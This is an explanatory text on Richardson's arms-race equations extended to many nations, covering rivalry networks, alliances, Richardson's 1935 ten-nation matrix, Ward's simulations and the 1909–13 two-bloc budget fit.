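Britain argued openly for years about which rivals to count. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, it adopted the two-power standard in 1889, assuming that the next two naval powers were France and Russia and that the United States might later be one of them. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament, according to its official record, Hansard, that the Naval Defence Act's building programme was meant to make the Royal Navy equal in fighting power to any two foreign navies by 1894.

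The standard limits how many rivals can provoke British building. In the previous section's invented example, Britain matches two navies that each add 0.4 ships for every new British one, and the dominant eigenvalue is −0.11. Adding a third navy with the same reaction leaves that eigenvalue unchanged if Britain still matches only two. If Britain tried to match all three, they would together add 1.2 ships for every new British one, and the race would grow without limit.

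In 1908 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, accepted a stricter definition of the standard, a 10% margin over the combined capital ships (the largest warships) of the next two powers (Hansard, 1908). In the example, this margin raises Britain's reaction to each rival from 1 to 1.1 and moves the eigenvalue from −0.11 to −0.06, which removes over two-fifths of the race's tendency to settle.

Others wanted Britain's navy to be twice as strong as that of its chief rival. In a question recorded in Hansard (1909), an MP asked for at least this much and presented it as the standard Britain had kept against France before it adopted the two-power rule. The Spectator (1909) called for two capital ships for every German one. A two-to-one standard against one rival has the same effect on stability as matching two equal navies.

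Nobody could settle which two navies ranked next after Britain's. When the Commons debated the standard in May 1909, Asquith conceded that the United States would come second "if you count vessels by noses", with more battleships than Germany. But a fleet based 3,000 miles away, with no coaling stations in between, was less of a threat than one based 300 miles away, and Asquith said the American fleet would not count under existing conditions. Two fleets under separate commands were also less effective than one fleet of the same total size. Both points imply smaller reaction coefficients in the equations. Britain should react less to a distant fleet than to a nearby one, and less to two navies than to a single navy of their combined size.

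Winston Churchill, then President of the Board of Trade, went further in a letter that an opponent read out in the debate. He wrote that the test was "the probability of the combination rather than the number of the Powers", and that no conceivable combination against Britain included the United States. The Conservative MP Arthur Lee replied that Britain had to judge other navies by what they could do, not what they intended, and that any exception made the standard worthless. Asquith, who thought people talked "a great deal of nonsense" about the standard, called it only a convenient rule of thumb and doubted that it would still be adequate some years later. Hansard records all these exchanges.

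Churchill's test explains when Martins's limit should apply. Governments react to the sum of their rivals' arms when they think the rivals might combine, and only to the strongest rival's when they think that unlikely. Adding a hostile but isolated power may therefore do little, while a rumour of a pact between two existing powers could raise everyone's total reaction even if no new power joins the race.

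### Who arms against whom

So far we have assumed that every nation could be a rival of every other. In most real systems, many pairs ignore each other, and the pattern of the remaining rivalries can affect stability more than the number of nations does.

Draw each nation as a point and join two points with a line if those nations arm against each other. Suppose again that all the fatigue coefficients equal α and that both sides of every rivalry react at k. The network can be written as a table A with a 1 for every pair of rivals and a 0 everywhere else. The armament matrix is then −α on the diagonal plus k times A, so its dominant eigenvalue is −α + kρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of A. The race is stable when

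α > kρ

In effect, ρ is the number of rivals that matters for stability. In an all-against-all race, ρ is n − 1, which again gives Martins's limit. In a ring, where each nation arms only against its two neighbours, ρ is 2 regardless of the number of nations.

A hub that faces all the other nations, which ignore one another, takes one more step. Let X be the hub's distance from the balance point and S the combined distance of the others:

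dX/dt = kS − αX

dS/dt = (n − 1)kX − αS

When one hub nation races against n − 1 others that arm only against it, the system can be treated as a two-nation race between the hub and the others combined. It is stable when α² > (n − 1)k², so the effective number of rivals, ρ, is the square root of n − 1. This lies between the n − 1 rivals the hub faces and the single rival each of the others faces.

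Five nations with α = 1 give these results. The chain is a ring with one rivalry removed:

| Pattern among five nations | Rivalries | ρ | Highest stable k | Dominant eigenvalue at k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All against all | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | +0.6 |
| Ring | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| One hub facing four | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Chain | 4 | 1.73 | 0.58 | −0.31 |

(At the highest stable k itself the eigenvalue is zero, so k has to stay just below it.)

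At k = 0.4, five nations that all fear one another are in a fast runaway race, but the same five settle if they form a ring in which each fears only its two neighbours. The hub and the chain have four rivalries each, yet the chain is more stable because no nation in it has more than two rivals. With a grievance of 1, each nation in the ring settles at 5 units, while in the hub the central nation settles at 7.2 and the others at 3.9 each.

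The ring and the hub have the same ρ only at five nations. With ten, ρ is still 2 for the ring but 3 for the hub, so at k = 0.4 the ring settles while arms levels in the hub grow without limit. At that k, the hub is stable only with seven nations or fewer. A power with many enemies can therefore destabilize a system even if those enemies have no quarrel with one another. If any nation has d rivals, ρ is at least the square root of d, whatever the rest of the network looks like, because the nation and its rivals already contain a hub. An alliance that ends a rivalry removes a line from the network, which can never raise ρ.

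*Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) describes a similar threshold in a model of how nations move between friendship and hostility. War breaks out across the system once nations become sensitive enough to whether their friendships and hostilities are consistent with one another. The critical sensitivity is inversely proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of biases between pairs. The highest stable k in an arms race, α/ρ, is likewise inversely proportional to the largest eigenvalue of its network, ρ.

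Some evidence comes from real networks, though of gangs instead of states. Botero, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Gang Confrontation*, used testimony from demobilized paramilitaries to map which gangs in Medellín, Colombia, fought each other in six periods between 1995 and 2014. They modelled violence with the same linear equation and set both fatigue and reaction to 1, which makes the system stable only if ρ is below 1. It was above 2 in every period, and periods with a higher ρ tended to have higher homicide rates.

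The correlation is suggestive, but it comes from only six periods, and the number of gangs also correlated with the homicide rate. The researchers found information on only 317 of the 671 gangs they identified. Their conclusion that the conflict was unstable is weaker still. A single feud between two gangs already has ρ = 1, so with these coefficients any gang with two enemies would make the network unstable. Without measured values of fatigue and reaction, ρ can rank the periods but can't show which were unstable.

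Botero and colleagues also found that the networks stayed connected when they deleted gangs at random but broke up when they deleted the best-connected ones. Which nation is removed also matters for stability in the five-nation hub, where removing an outer nation lowers ρ only from 2 to 1.73, whereas removing the central nation ends every rivalry.

### When another nation joins

Take the previous section's stable pair, with α = 1, k = 0.6 and a grievance of 1. A third nation with the same fatigue and grievance now enters, and it and each of the original two react to each other at e. With S for the pair's combined distance from the balance point and Z for the entrant's,

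dS/dt = −0.4S + 2eZ

dZ/dt = eS − Z

The race is stable when 0.4 × 1 > 2e², or when e is below √0.2, about 0.447:

| e | Dominant eigenvalue | Each original nation | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.29 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.18 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | +0.07 | runaway | runaway |

So the entrant can make the race unstable even if its rivalry with the other two is milder than theirs with each other. The closer the original pair is to instability, the less rivalry the entrant has to add. If the two had started with k = 0.9, an e of 0.23 would have been enough.

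If the entrant reacts to each of the others with coefficient a and they react to it with a different coefficient b, the condition for stability becomes ab < 0.2, so either coefficient can be very large if the other is small enough. A follower, which arms in response to the others while nobody arms in response to it, has b = 0 and can't make the race unstable as long as its own fatigue is positive. With a = 2, it would end up with 11 units while the two nations it fears stayed at 2.5 each. If they began to react to it, the race would run away once b passed 0.1.

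The reverse case is a nation that others fear but that arms purely for its own reasons, so that a = 0. If it holds one unit of arms and each of the original pair reacts to it at 0.6, each of them rises from 2.5 units to 4 and settles there. Such a nation raises the level of arms but can't cause a runaway, because its arms don't respond to the others' and so no feedback loop runs through it.

All this assumes that the original two keep reacting to each other as before. If each has a fixed total reaction of 0.6 and divides it equally between its two rivals, and the entrant does the same, the dominant eigenvalue stays at −0.4. A new entrant can also stop a runaway race if it draws attention away from a rival that responds and towards one that doesn't. Two nations with k = 1.2 arm without limit on their own. If each shifts half of its reaction to a newcomer whose arms stay at one unit, their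 reaction to each other falls to 0.6 and their arms settle at 4 units each. This supports Deutsch and Singer's argument better than divided attention alone, but it requires governments to direct much of their fear at a power that isn't competing with them.

Lee's demand that Britain count the American fleet could have worked in this way. Suppose the United States was building for reasons of its own and took one of the two places in the standard, while the navy in the other place still reacted to Britain at 0.4. Only one responsive rival would then be driving British building, and the dominant eigenvalue would be −0.37 instead of −0.11. Britain might have needed a bigger fleet to match the Americans, but its race with the European navies would have been further from runaway growth.

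## Richardson's ten-nation model of 1935

The examples so far mostly use invented coefficients. In September 1938 Richardson tried to write down realistic ones for ten nations as they were in 1935: Czechoslovakia, China, France, Germany, Great Britain and Northern Ireland, Italy, Japan, Poland, the United States and the Soviet Union. Time reported his equations in 1935, alongside news that Japan was threatening China again and that Italy was mobilizing another 45,000 men for a possible war in Abyssinia.

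A matrix for ten nations needs 90 reaction coefficients and ten fatigue coefficients. Richardson estimated them from his general impression of the friendships and animosities of nations, not from budgets. He had formed that impression over several years of following public comment, especially on British radio and in the Glasgow Herald. He presented the result "with apologies to all concerned", as an act "not only of science but also of art or perhaps, alas, of caricature".

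The political scientist Michael Ward reprints the apology and a ten-nation matrix in a chapter of the book on Richardson that Gleditsch edited. The apology comes from page 193 of *Arms and Insecurity* and the matrix from page 202, so Richardson may have revised some of the numbers in between.

### The scale of the numbers

Richardson printed every coefficient multiplied by 30, which gave him whole numbers. Six of the ten nations have −30 on the diagonal, which after division by 30 is a fatigue rate of 1 per year. At that rate, fatigue alone would halve a nation's excess arms in about eight months. If the rate were 30 per year, halving would take about eight days, and no government changes its budget that fast.

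Ward gives the determinant as −0.37, which fits only the divided coefficients. The ten fatigue coefficients multiply to 0.945 after the division and to about 560 trillion before it.

These are the row totals, with every coefficient divided by 30:

| Nation | Fatigue coefficient | Sum of its reaction coefficients | Nations it reacts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 1.0 | 0.10 | 2 |
| China | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
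| France | 1.8 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 5.50 | 5 |
| Great Britain and N. Ireland | 1.5 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Italy | 0.5 | 2.40 | 3 |
| Japan | 1.0 | 2.80 | 3 |
| Poland | 1.0 | 0.70 | 3 |
| United States | 0.7 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Soviet Union | 1.0 | 0.77 | 6 |

### Some of the entries

The printed entry for Germany's reaction to Czechoslovakia is 36, and the entry for Czechoslovakia's reaction to Germany is 2. Richardson thus judged that Germany, though the larger country, reacted more strongly, adding 1.2 units of arms a year for each unit Czechoslovakia held, while Czechoslovakia added only 0.07 units a year for each German unit.

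The Czechoslovaks may have felt unsafe despite the low number, because Germany had many more units for them to react to. If Germany held 18 times as many arms as Czechoslovakia, the two reactions would add the same amount to each country's arms each year. A small economy also couldn't have matched a large one unit for unit, whatever its government feared.

Of the 90 reaction coefficients, 56 are zero. A coefficient can be zero for two reasons, which the equations do not distinguish. China and Czechoslovakia have zeros for each other because they were far apart and had no quarrel. France and Czechoslovakia have zeros for each other because they were allies, and Richardson's rule, which Šiljak quotes, was that the coefficients between allies "sink to zero".

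France has the largest fatigue coefficient on the diagonal, at 1.8 per year, and Italy the smallest, at 0.5. Britain's 1.5 is second to France's, although Ward names Britain as the most constrained country. Left alone, France would shed half of any excess arms in under five months, while Italy would take almost seventeen.

### An unstable whole made of mostly stable pairs

Germany, Italy and Japan, which signed the Tripartite Pact in 1940, fail the row-sum test badly. Together they account for nearly three-quarters of the total reaction in the matrix. China's reactions exactly equal its fatigue, and the other six nations pass.

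Failing that test does not by itself prove that the race is unstable, but the determinant of Richardson's matrix does. The determinant is the product of the ten eigenvalues, which is positive in a stable race of ten nations. Richardson's is negative, so at least one eigenvalue must be positive, and the race runs away. This result does not depend on the scale of the coefficients, since multiplying them all by 30 would speed the race up thirtyfold without changing the sign of any eigenvalue.

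Most of the pairs, by contrast, would settle if left alone. Germany and Czechoslovakia have a loop strength of only 1.2 × 0.067, or 0.08. For the other pairs, we can assume the worst by treating the largest number in each nation's row as its reaction to the other. For Germany and the Soviet Union, the largest printed numbers are 72 and 8. Their product is 576, well under 900, the product of the two fatigue coefficients, so this pair is stable even in the worst case. Forty of the 45 pairs pass in the same way. The check is too crude to show whether the other five are stable, and all five are among Germany, Italy, Japan and China. The instability probably comes more from how the rivalries combine than from any single one of them.

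Ten pages before his apology for the table, Richardson remarked that the world would most of the time "be content with just enough stability". This could mean that governments stop worrying once arms are no longer visibly growing out of control, and so leave the dominant eigenvalue only slightly below zero. Nations would then remain heavily armed, and a small change could make the race unstable. For ten identical nations that all react to one another, with a fatigue coefficient of 1, a grievance of 1 and a reaction coefficient of 0.11, the dominant eigenvalue is −0.01. The race is stable, but each nation ends up with 100 units of arms, a hundred times what it would hold alone. If the reaction coefficient rises to 0.112, an increase of less than 2%, arms grow without limit.

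### What the judgments can support

Critics can use Richardson's table to find out which opinions his verdict depends on. If we divide Germany's reactions by six, Italy's by five and Japan's by three, and leave the other seven rows unchanged, fatigue exceeds reaction in every row except China's, where the two are still equal. Giving China a slightly larger weight in Šiljak's test then shows that the race is stable. To reach stability this way, a reader would have to believe that Richardson had exaggerated the belligerence of the German, Italian and Japanese governments by a very large amount.

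But we can't tell from the matrix whether the opinions were right. Richardson wrote them down in the month of the Munich crisis, when Germany was threatening to take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia by force. He knew what Germany, Italy and Japan had done since 1935 and could easily have let it influence his opinions about that year. He also depended on what British journalists chose to report. Someone who had followed the Berlin or Moscow press would probably have filled in the matrix differently, and perhaps reached a different conclusion about who was reacting to whom.

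The numbers look more exact than the judgments behind them. The row for Germany, for example, contains both a 3 and a 72. A newspaper reader may know that Germany was more hostile to one neighbour than to another, but could hardly know that it was twelve times as hostile. The stability tests multiply such ratios together.

### Ward's simulation

Richardson had no practical way to use these equations to compute how ten nations' arms would change over time. Eight decades later, Ward did it in a weekend and knew of nobody who had done it before. The simulation used Richardson's coefficients and started from the military budgets in Richardson's own source, The Literary Digest of 23 February 1935. Ward plotted the results for France, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union, and arms grew explosively in all four.

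The starting budgets had little influence on that outcome. With these coefficients, the race grows without limit from any starting point at which the nations hold arms, as long as no grievance is negative. This can be worked out from the matrix that Richardson filled in by hand, and the simulation adds the paths that the budgets follow.

French and British arms still grow exponentially along with the rest, but strong fatigue and weak reactions restrict their size relative to the largest power's. Once the leading pattern dominates, France's arms can't exceed about 15% of the largest power's, because France's reaction coefficients add up to 0.27 and its fatigue coefficient is 1.8. The corresponding limit for Britain is about 27%.

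Ward points out that spending by these countries did grow exponentially, and that they were at war by September 1939. Ward still thinks the simulated growth is too explosive, because Richardson underestimated how much high spending discourages further increases, at least in peacetime, and let nations react to too many others, including potential allies. Correcting these errors would push the race towards stability, but Ward doesn't calculate whether the race would become stable.

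Ward would also prefer to model stocks of weapons, with spending as the flow that adds to them, because a rival has to worry about what the money buys. But comparable counts of weapons are hard to get, and even the CIA struggled to produce them in the 1970s and 1980s.

Richardson himself tried to compare the ten-nation model with the arms race before the Second World War. The attempt had little success, according to *Rüstungsdynamik im internationalen System* (Rattinger 1975), a German study of arms race models. Richardson followed only the pattern that belongs to the largest eigenvalue, and he still had to let the coefficients change over time. Allowing for trade between the nations hardly helped.

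He got somewhat better results when he went back to two sides, with Germany against Britain, France and the Soviet Union combined. One set of coefficients then covered 1933 to 1938, but the values had to change considerably in 1921 and again in 1933, and the model doesn't explain why. Rattinger concludes that Richardson's models can fit almost any data with enough auxiliary assumptions. Part of the problem may be that Richardson treated nearly twenty years of military spending as one arms race when it could have contained several shorter ones.

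That is a serious objection to using the 1935 matrix as a forecast. If the coefficients changed so much in 1933, those for 1935 might not have held for long either, and a runaway calculated from them shows only where the nations were heading at the time.

### A matrix for thirteen countries today

Ward proposes using software instead of a person to read the news. The ICEWS database draws on more than 45 million news stories from over 300 sources, going back to 1990. A program codes each event by who did what to whom, using twenty main categories of action. Ward counts the events in the five most hostile categories, from coercion to mass violence, for every pair among thirteen countries in 2017. Arms levels come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose figures for that year range from $10 billion for Pakistan to $597 billion for the United States, with China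 second at $228 billion. Ward had to estimate North Korea's figure, at $13 billion.

Anyone can repeat this count for any year, which is an advantage over Richardson's method. But it counts hostile events and doesn't measure how one country's arms lead another to arm. Ward's network for 2017 shows a good deal of conflict from Israel to Germany, though the two are not military rivals. North Korea's row contains only three events, although the country carried out its first intercontinental missile tests and its largest nuclear test that year. Its neighbours had strong reason to react to those weapons, even though testing a missile isn't an assault on anyone.

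Even the direction of the reactions is uncertain. The largest count, 174, is for Pakistan and India. According to the caption of Ward's table, the country in each row is the sender, which would make Pakistan the more aggressive side, but in the discussion Ward names India as the largest sender and Pakistan as the largest receiver. It is also unclear which country should get the large reaction coefficient, since a country might arm because it is attacked or attack because it is hostile.

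Two things are missing before these counts could become an armament matrix. One is the diagonal, because news of clashes between countries contains nothing about how the cost of arms restrains each government at home. Ward suggests that fatigue must roughly offset each country's total reaction, since most military budgets were changing slowly. Saudi Arabia's grew by 9% in 2017, those of China, India and Israel by about 5 or 6%, and most others by very little. (Ward calls Russia's decline insubstantial, but in the same SIPRI figures it is 20%.)

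This suggestion would fix the answer in advance. If fatigue exactly offset reaction in every row, the dominant eigenvalue would be zero whatever the countries were doing to one another, so a peaceful world and one full of border wars would be equally stable in the model.

The scale is also missing. Someone has to decide how many hostile events correspond to a reaction coefficient of 1 per year. If the number is 100, the count of 174 becomes a coefficient of 1.74, and if it is 1,000, the coefficient is 0.174. When fatigue is measured separately, this choice alone can determine whether the model predicts a stable race or a runaway one. Richardson did not have this problem because he judged fatigue and reaction together, on the same scale.

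Ward eventually adjusts the coefficients until the simulated budgets follow the real ones. With grievances included, the model has 182 coefficients for thirteen countries, and each further year of SIPRI data adds only thirteen budgets.

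## How alliances change the race between blocs

Under Richardson's rule, the reaction coefficients between allies fall to zero and the rest of the armament matrix stays the same. In his equations, an alliance therefore ends the arms race between its members, but they and outsiders go on reacting to each other as before.

Under this rule an alliance can never make a race less stable, but real alliances may, because outsiders may fear a pact more than they feared its members separately, and because some allies were not racing each other beforehand, so their alliance ended no race between them.

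### Four nations and two alliances

When the four identical nations with α = 1, k = 0.4 and a grievance of 1 all arm against each other, the largest eigenvalue is 3 × 0.4 − 1 = +0.2 and the race runs away. If A allies with B, and C with D, each nation has two rivals instead of three. The largest eigenvalue falls to 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and each nation's arms settle at 5 units.

| Alliances | Dominant eigenvalue | Where arms settle |
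|---|---|---|
| None | +0.2 | runaway |
| A with B only | +0.02 | runaway |
| A with B, C with D | −0.2 | 5 each |
| A, B and C against D | −0.31 | 2.7 for each ally, 4.2 for D |
| All four together | −1 | 1 each |

A single alliance slows the race here but does not quite stop it, because C and D still arm against everybody. Once the leading pattern takes over, arms would take about 28 years to double instead of three and a half.

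The race can be stable even if the allies don't trust each other completely. If each member still reacts to its partner with strength w, the eigenvalue is 0.8 + w − 1, which is negative when w is below 0.2. The allies therefore have to reduce their old reaction to each other, 0.4, by more than half.

Alliances allow more nations to settle, but only up to a limit. In two equal blocs, each of n nations faces n/2 rivals instead of n − 1. At k = 0.4, at most three nations can settle without alliances, but five can barely settle if they split two against three. Six nations in two blocs of three run away at a rate of +0.2, the same as four nations without alliances.

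*Spontaneous coalition forming* models how countries group themselves into coalitions. In its account of the Cold War, stability came from each alliance neutralizing the conflicts among its own members, and the opposition between the two alliances contributed nothing. A single alliance would have been just as stable, and the break-up of the Warsaw Pact brought instability because the old conflicts were no longer suppressed. In the four-nation example, arms also settle both with a single alliance and with two opposed ones, so the eigenvalue has the same sign in each case. However, they settle at 1 unit per nation with a single alliance and at 5 with two.

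### Šiljak's theorem

Šiljak proved that the calming effect doesn't depend on the nations being alike. He multiplied each reaction coefficient kᵢⱼ by a number eᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the old hostility in place, 0 represents a complete alliance or neutrality, and anything in between is a partial reconciliation. A race is "connectively stable" if it settles for every possible choice of these numbers. He showed that this happens exactly when the race settles with all of them at 1.

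A race that is stable for every possible choice is stable at full hostility, because full hostility is one of those choices. Conversely, if the race is stable at full hostility, it is stable for every other choice, by an argument similar to the proof that every part of a stable race is stable. Lowering a reaction coefficient, like removing a nation, can only reduce the weighted reactions, so the weights that passed the stability test at full hostility still pass it.

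Lower coefficients can't raise the balance levels either. Šiljak shows this by comparing the inverses of the two armament matrices, but it is easier to see by following the arms themselves:

1. Start the new race at the old balance levels, where each nation's fatigue used to cancel its reactions and grievance exactly. Some reactions are now weaker, so some nations' arms start to fall and nobody's rise.
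2. Each fall weakens the reactions of that nation's rivals, so their arms can only fall or stay where they are.
3. Since the new race is stable, arms settle at its balance point, having never risen on the way. No nation ends up with more than it had before.

This last result also applies to the nations left out of the alliance. With k = 0.3 instead of 0.4, four nations without alliances settle at 10 units each. If A and B ally, they drop to 3.8 units each. C and D still arm against everyone, but they drop to 4.7 each because they have less to react to.

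The theorem doesn't cover a race that is already running away, as the single alliance at k = 0.4 shows. It also doesn't cover a nation that changes sides, because its coefficients towards its former allies go up, or coefficients that fall below zero. Beckmann and colleagues let the coefficients between allies become negative, because a nation may cut its own arms when its partner adds some. In their example of two allies against a common enemy, each party has a fatigue coefficient of 0.05 and every reaction coefficient has a magnitude of 0.1. The matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real (0.05, 0.05 and −0.25), although Beckmann and colleagues call them imaginary and describe the result as an unstable vortex. Arms grow without spiralling, at a rate of 0.05, compared with 0.09 if the allies ignored each other.

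### When outsiders take fright

Šiljak concedes that countries outside an alliance may react more strongly to its members once it exists. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that no coefficient rises. The weights still show how large an increase is possible while the race stays stable.

In the earlier example of four nations in two pairs, let c be the reaction coefficient between nations in opposite pairs. The dominant eigenvalue is then 2c − 1. If the pacts frighten both sides enough to raise c from 0.4 to above 0.5, the race runs away again. Between 0.5 and 0.6, it still grows more slowly than it did without alliances. Above 0.6, the four nations would have done better to stay unallied.

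A stable race can become unstable in this way. At k = 0.3 the four unallied nations settle, with an eigenvalue of −0.1. If they form two pairs and c rises to 0.55, their arms grow without limit. If only one side becomes more fearful and the other keeps reacting at 0.4, the fearful side's coefficient can rise to 0.625 before the race becomes unstable, because stability depends on the product of the two sides' coefficients.

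So when should the calming effect win? Suppose each nation reacted to its future ally at w before the pacts and to each of the other two at k. Its total reaction was w + 2k, and afterwards it is 2c. The alliances calm the race if

c − k < w/2

The inequality means that the extra fear between the blocs must be less than half the fear that disappeared within each pair. For two blocs with m members each, the right-hand side becomes w(m − 1)/m, which approaches w as the blocs grow. Large alliances can therefore alarm their opponents more and still satisfy the inequality, provided that their members really were rivals before they allied.

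If the allies weren't rivals before, w is zero and there is nothing to gain. When two distant countries with no reason to fear each other's armies ally only because they share an enemy, they remove no rivalry, so any alarm they cause is a net loss for stability. France and Russia were close to this case when they allied in the 1890s. Two neighbours with a history of war between them have much more to gain from an alliance.

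They may also be the allies least likely to stop arming against each other. Italy and Austria-Hungary were formally allies before the First World War, but *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) reports that between 1904 and 1911 they were fortifying the Alps and building battleships for the Adriatic against each other. Richardson's rule would have set both matrix entries for this pair to zero, even though the two countries were in an arms race.

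How much a pact alarms outsiders probably depends on what the allies do together. A promise of support in a crisis changes less than joint war plans. France and Russia intensified their staff talks in 1912, and in December 1913 they agreed on railways that would have brought mobilized Russian divisions to the front up to 30% faster by 1917–18. Stevenson reports that the German General Staff thought the shifting military balance endangered its plan to attack France first, and that the army laws of 1912 and 1913 were meant to keep the plan viable. But Russia was also recovering on its own from its defeat by Japan, and there is no way to tell how much of the German reaction was to the alliance and how much to Russia's recovery.

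Alliances can also raise the total reaction without making anyone more hostile to any particular rival. Churchill's test for the two-power standard was whether rivals were likely to combine. Suppose four unallied nations each expect to fight one enemy at a time, and so react only to the strongest of the others, with a coefficient of 0.4. The dominant eigenvalue is −0.6 and each nation settles at 1.67 units of arms. If they form two pairs, each nation must expect to fight two enemies at once and reacts to both at 0.4. The eigenvalue rises to −0.2 and arms triple to 5 units each. The alliances have moved the race closer to runaway even though no coefficient has risen above 0.4. Richardson's rule predicts the wrong direction in this example because he assumed that governments had been adding up all their rivals from the start.

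### The price of an even balance

According to balance-of-power theory, states join the weaker side and so keep any one side from dominating. The political scientist Philip Schrodt linked this idea to Richardson's equations in *The Richardson N-Nation Model and the Balance of Power* (1978). A small calculation shows that the theory and the equations do not fit together easily.

If p identical nations face q others, and nobody arms against an ally, the effective number of rivals ρ is √(pq). For a given number of nations this is largest when the two blocs are equal. Here are six nations with α = 1, k = 0.3 and a grievance of 1:

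| Blocs | Dominant eigenvalue | Each member of the smaller bloc | Each member of the larger bloc | Total arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | −0.10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 against 4 | −0.15 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 38.6 |
| 1 against 5 | −0.33 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 16.4 |

An even split leaves nine rivalries, compared with eight or five for the uneven splits, so it has the highest arms levels and is the closest to runaway. If a nation in the bloc of four joins the weaker side, as it should under the theory, every nation's arms increase, including its own.

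The weaker side also offsets part of its disadvantage without gaining an ally. In the middle row, the larger bloc has twice as many members but only about 1.45 times as many arms, because each member of the smaller bloc faces four rivals and arms more heavily in response.

None of this refutes balance-of-power theory, which is about domination and war. The equations don't model attacks, and governments might gladly pay for 60 units of arms if a balance between the blocs deterred an attack that an imbalance would invite.

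### When a bloc counts as one nation

Most applications of Richardson's equations to alliances, including his own best-known one, add up each side's arms and treat each total as if it belonged to a single nation. This is exact only under certain conditions.

Adding the equations of two allies, A and B, gives the rate at which their total arms change. If both have the same fatigue coefficient α, the drag on their total is α times the total, however they divide the arms between them. If their coefficients differ, the drag depends on which of them holds the arms, so the total alone no longer determines how fast it changes. For the total to be enough, a unit of arms must also provoke the same total reaction from the other bloc whichever ally owns it. When both blocs meet these conditions, their totals obey the two-nation equations from any starting point.

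A slightly different condition is enough to determine stability. Within each bloc, the members must have equal fatigue and an equal total reaction to the other bloc. The allies can then all move away from the balance point in step. Every nation's arms rise together in this pattern, so it corresponds to the dominant eigenvalue. The two-nation test αβ > kl therefore gives the right answer, with k and l now standing for each member's total reaction. For the four nations above, each total is 0.8, and 1 × 1 is greater than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the race is stable.

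When a bloc's members are unequal, the usual shortcut of averaging them can hide a runaway race. Suppose A and C react to each other at 1.2 and B and D at 0.4, with no other reactions. The average total reaction in each bloc is still 0.8, so the averaged model has an eigenvalue of −0.2 and predicts that arms will settle. But A and C are unstable as a pair, and the true eigenvalue is +0.2.

Averaging fatigue is just as risky. Suppose every nation again reacts at 0.4 to each member of the other bloc, but A has a fatigue coefficient of 1.8 and B one of 0.2, which still average 1. If the other bloc adds one unit of arms and keeps it, A adds 0.4/1.8, or about 0.2 units, before fatigue stops it, while B adds 0.4/0.2, or 2 units. Together they add 2.2 units, where the averaged model predicts 0.8. The other bloc then adds 0.8 units for each of those, so each full round is about 1.8 times as large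 as the last. The race grows without limit, at a rate of +0.13.

If allies react equally but have different fatigue coefficients, averaging those coefficients always makes the race look calmer than it is, because the ally with the least fatigue does most of the arming. The correct figure is the harmonic mean, which is 0.36 in this case. The error is small when the allies' coefficients are similar. In Richardson's 1935 table, the coefficients for France and the Soviet Union are 1.8 and 1.0, which have an average of 1.4 and a harmonic mean of about 1.29.

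### France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary

Richardson tested this two-bloc version by fitting a straight line to the budgets of 1909 to 1913. He presented the fit at the British Association's meeting in Cambridge in 1938 and published it in *Nature* that October, in *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938). The fit relies on interpreting x as threats minus co-operation, which the paper also introduced.

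Write U and V for the two blocs' defence budgets, and U₀ and V₀ for their co-operation, which he took to be constant. With equal coefficients on both sides, which he justified by the similar size of the alliances, adding the two equations gives

d(U + V)/dt = (k − α)(U + V − C), where C = U₀ + V₀ − (g + h)/(k − α)

If this is right, a graph of the yearly increase against the total should be a straight line with slope k − α that reaches zero at C. These are the budgets in millions of pounds, as *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces them, with subtotals for the blocs added:

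| Year | France | Russia | *France and Russia* | Germany | Austria-Hungary | *Germany and Austria-Hungary* | **Total** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 115.3 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 83.9 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 119.4 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 127.8 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 87.1 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 145.0 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 93.7 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 166.7 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 122.3 | 289.0 |

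The total rose by £5.6 million between 1909 and 1910 and was about £202 million halfway through that period, so the first point on the graph is (202, 5.6). The other three are (209.9, 10.1), (226.8, 23.8) and (263.9, 50.3). The line through all four points has a slope of 0.73 per year and accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the increases. It reaches zero at £195 million, which Richardson read as £194 million.

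In a passage that Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes, Richardson said he was "incredulous" at the fit. He looked for a simple mistake, found none, and decided that foreign politics in those years had been about halfway between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man". He interpreted the £195 million as the defence spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset. Actual spending in 1909 was about £4 million higher, so the race began.

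Taken literally, this means that cutting the four budgets of 1909 by 3% would have sent them into steady decline. That is hard to believe, since Germany cut its budget by nearly 2% the next year and the total kept rising.

The slope measures only the difference k − α, so arms lobbies at home could explain it as well as rivalry could. With k = 1.73 and α = 1, each bloc responds strongly to the other. With k = 0 and α = −0.73, each ignores the other, and its own arms lead it to buy more. Both cases produce the same line for the total.

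The two versions predict different changes in the gap between the blocs. If the blocs were reacting to each other with equal coefficients and positive fatigue, the gap should have approached a fixed size in smaller and smaller steps. If each was growing for its own reasons, the gap should have moved further from its starting point in larger and larger steps. France and Russia's lead widened by £2.6 million, then £6.7 million, then £10.6 million, which looks more like separate growth, but in 1913 it shrank by £6.9 million. Neither version fits all four years, and the straight line appears only when the two sides are added together.

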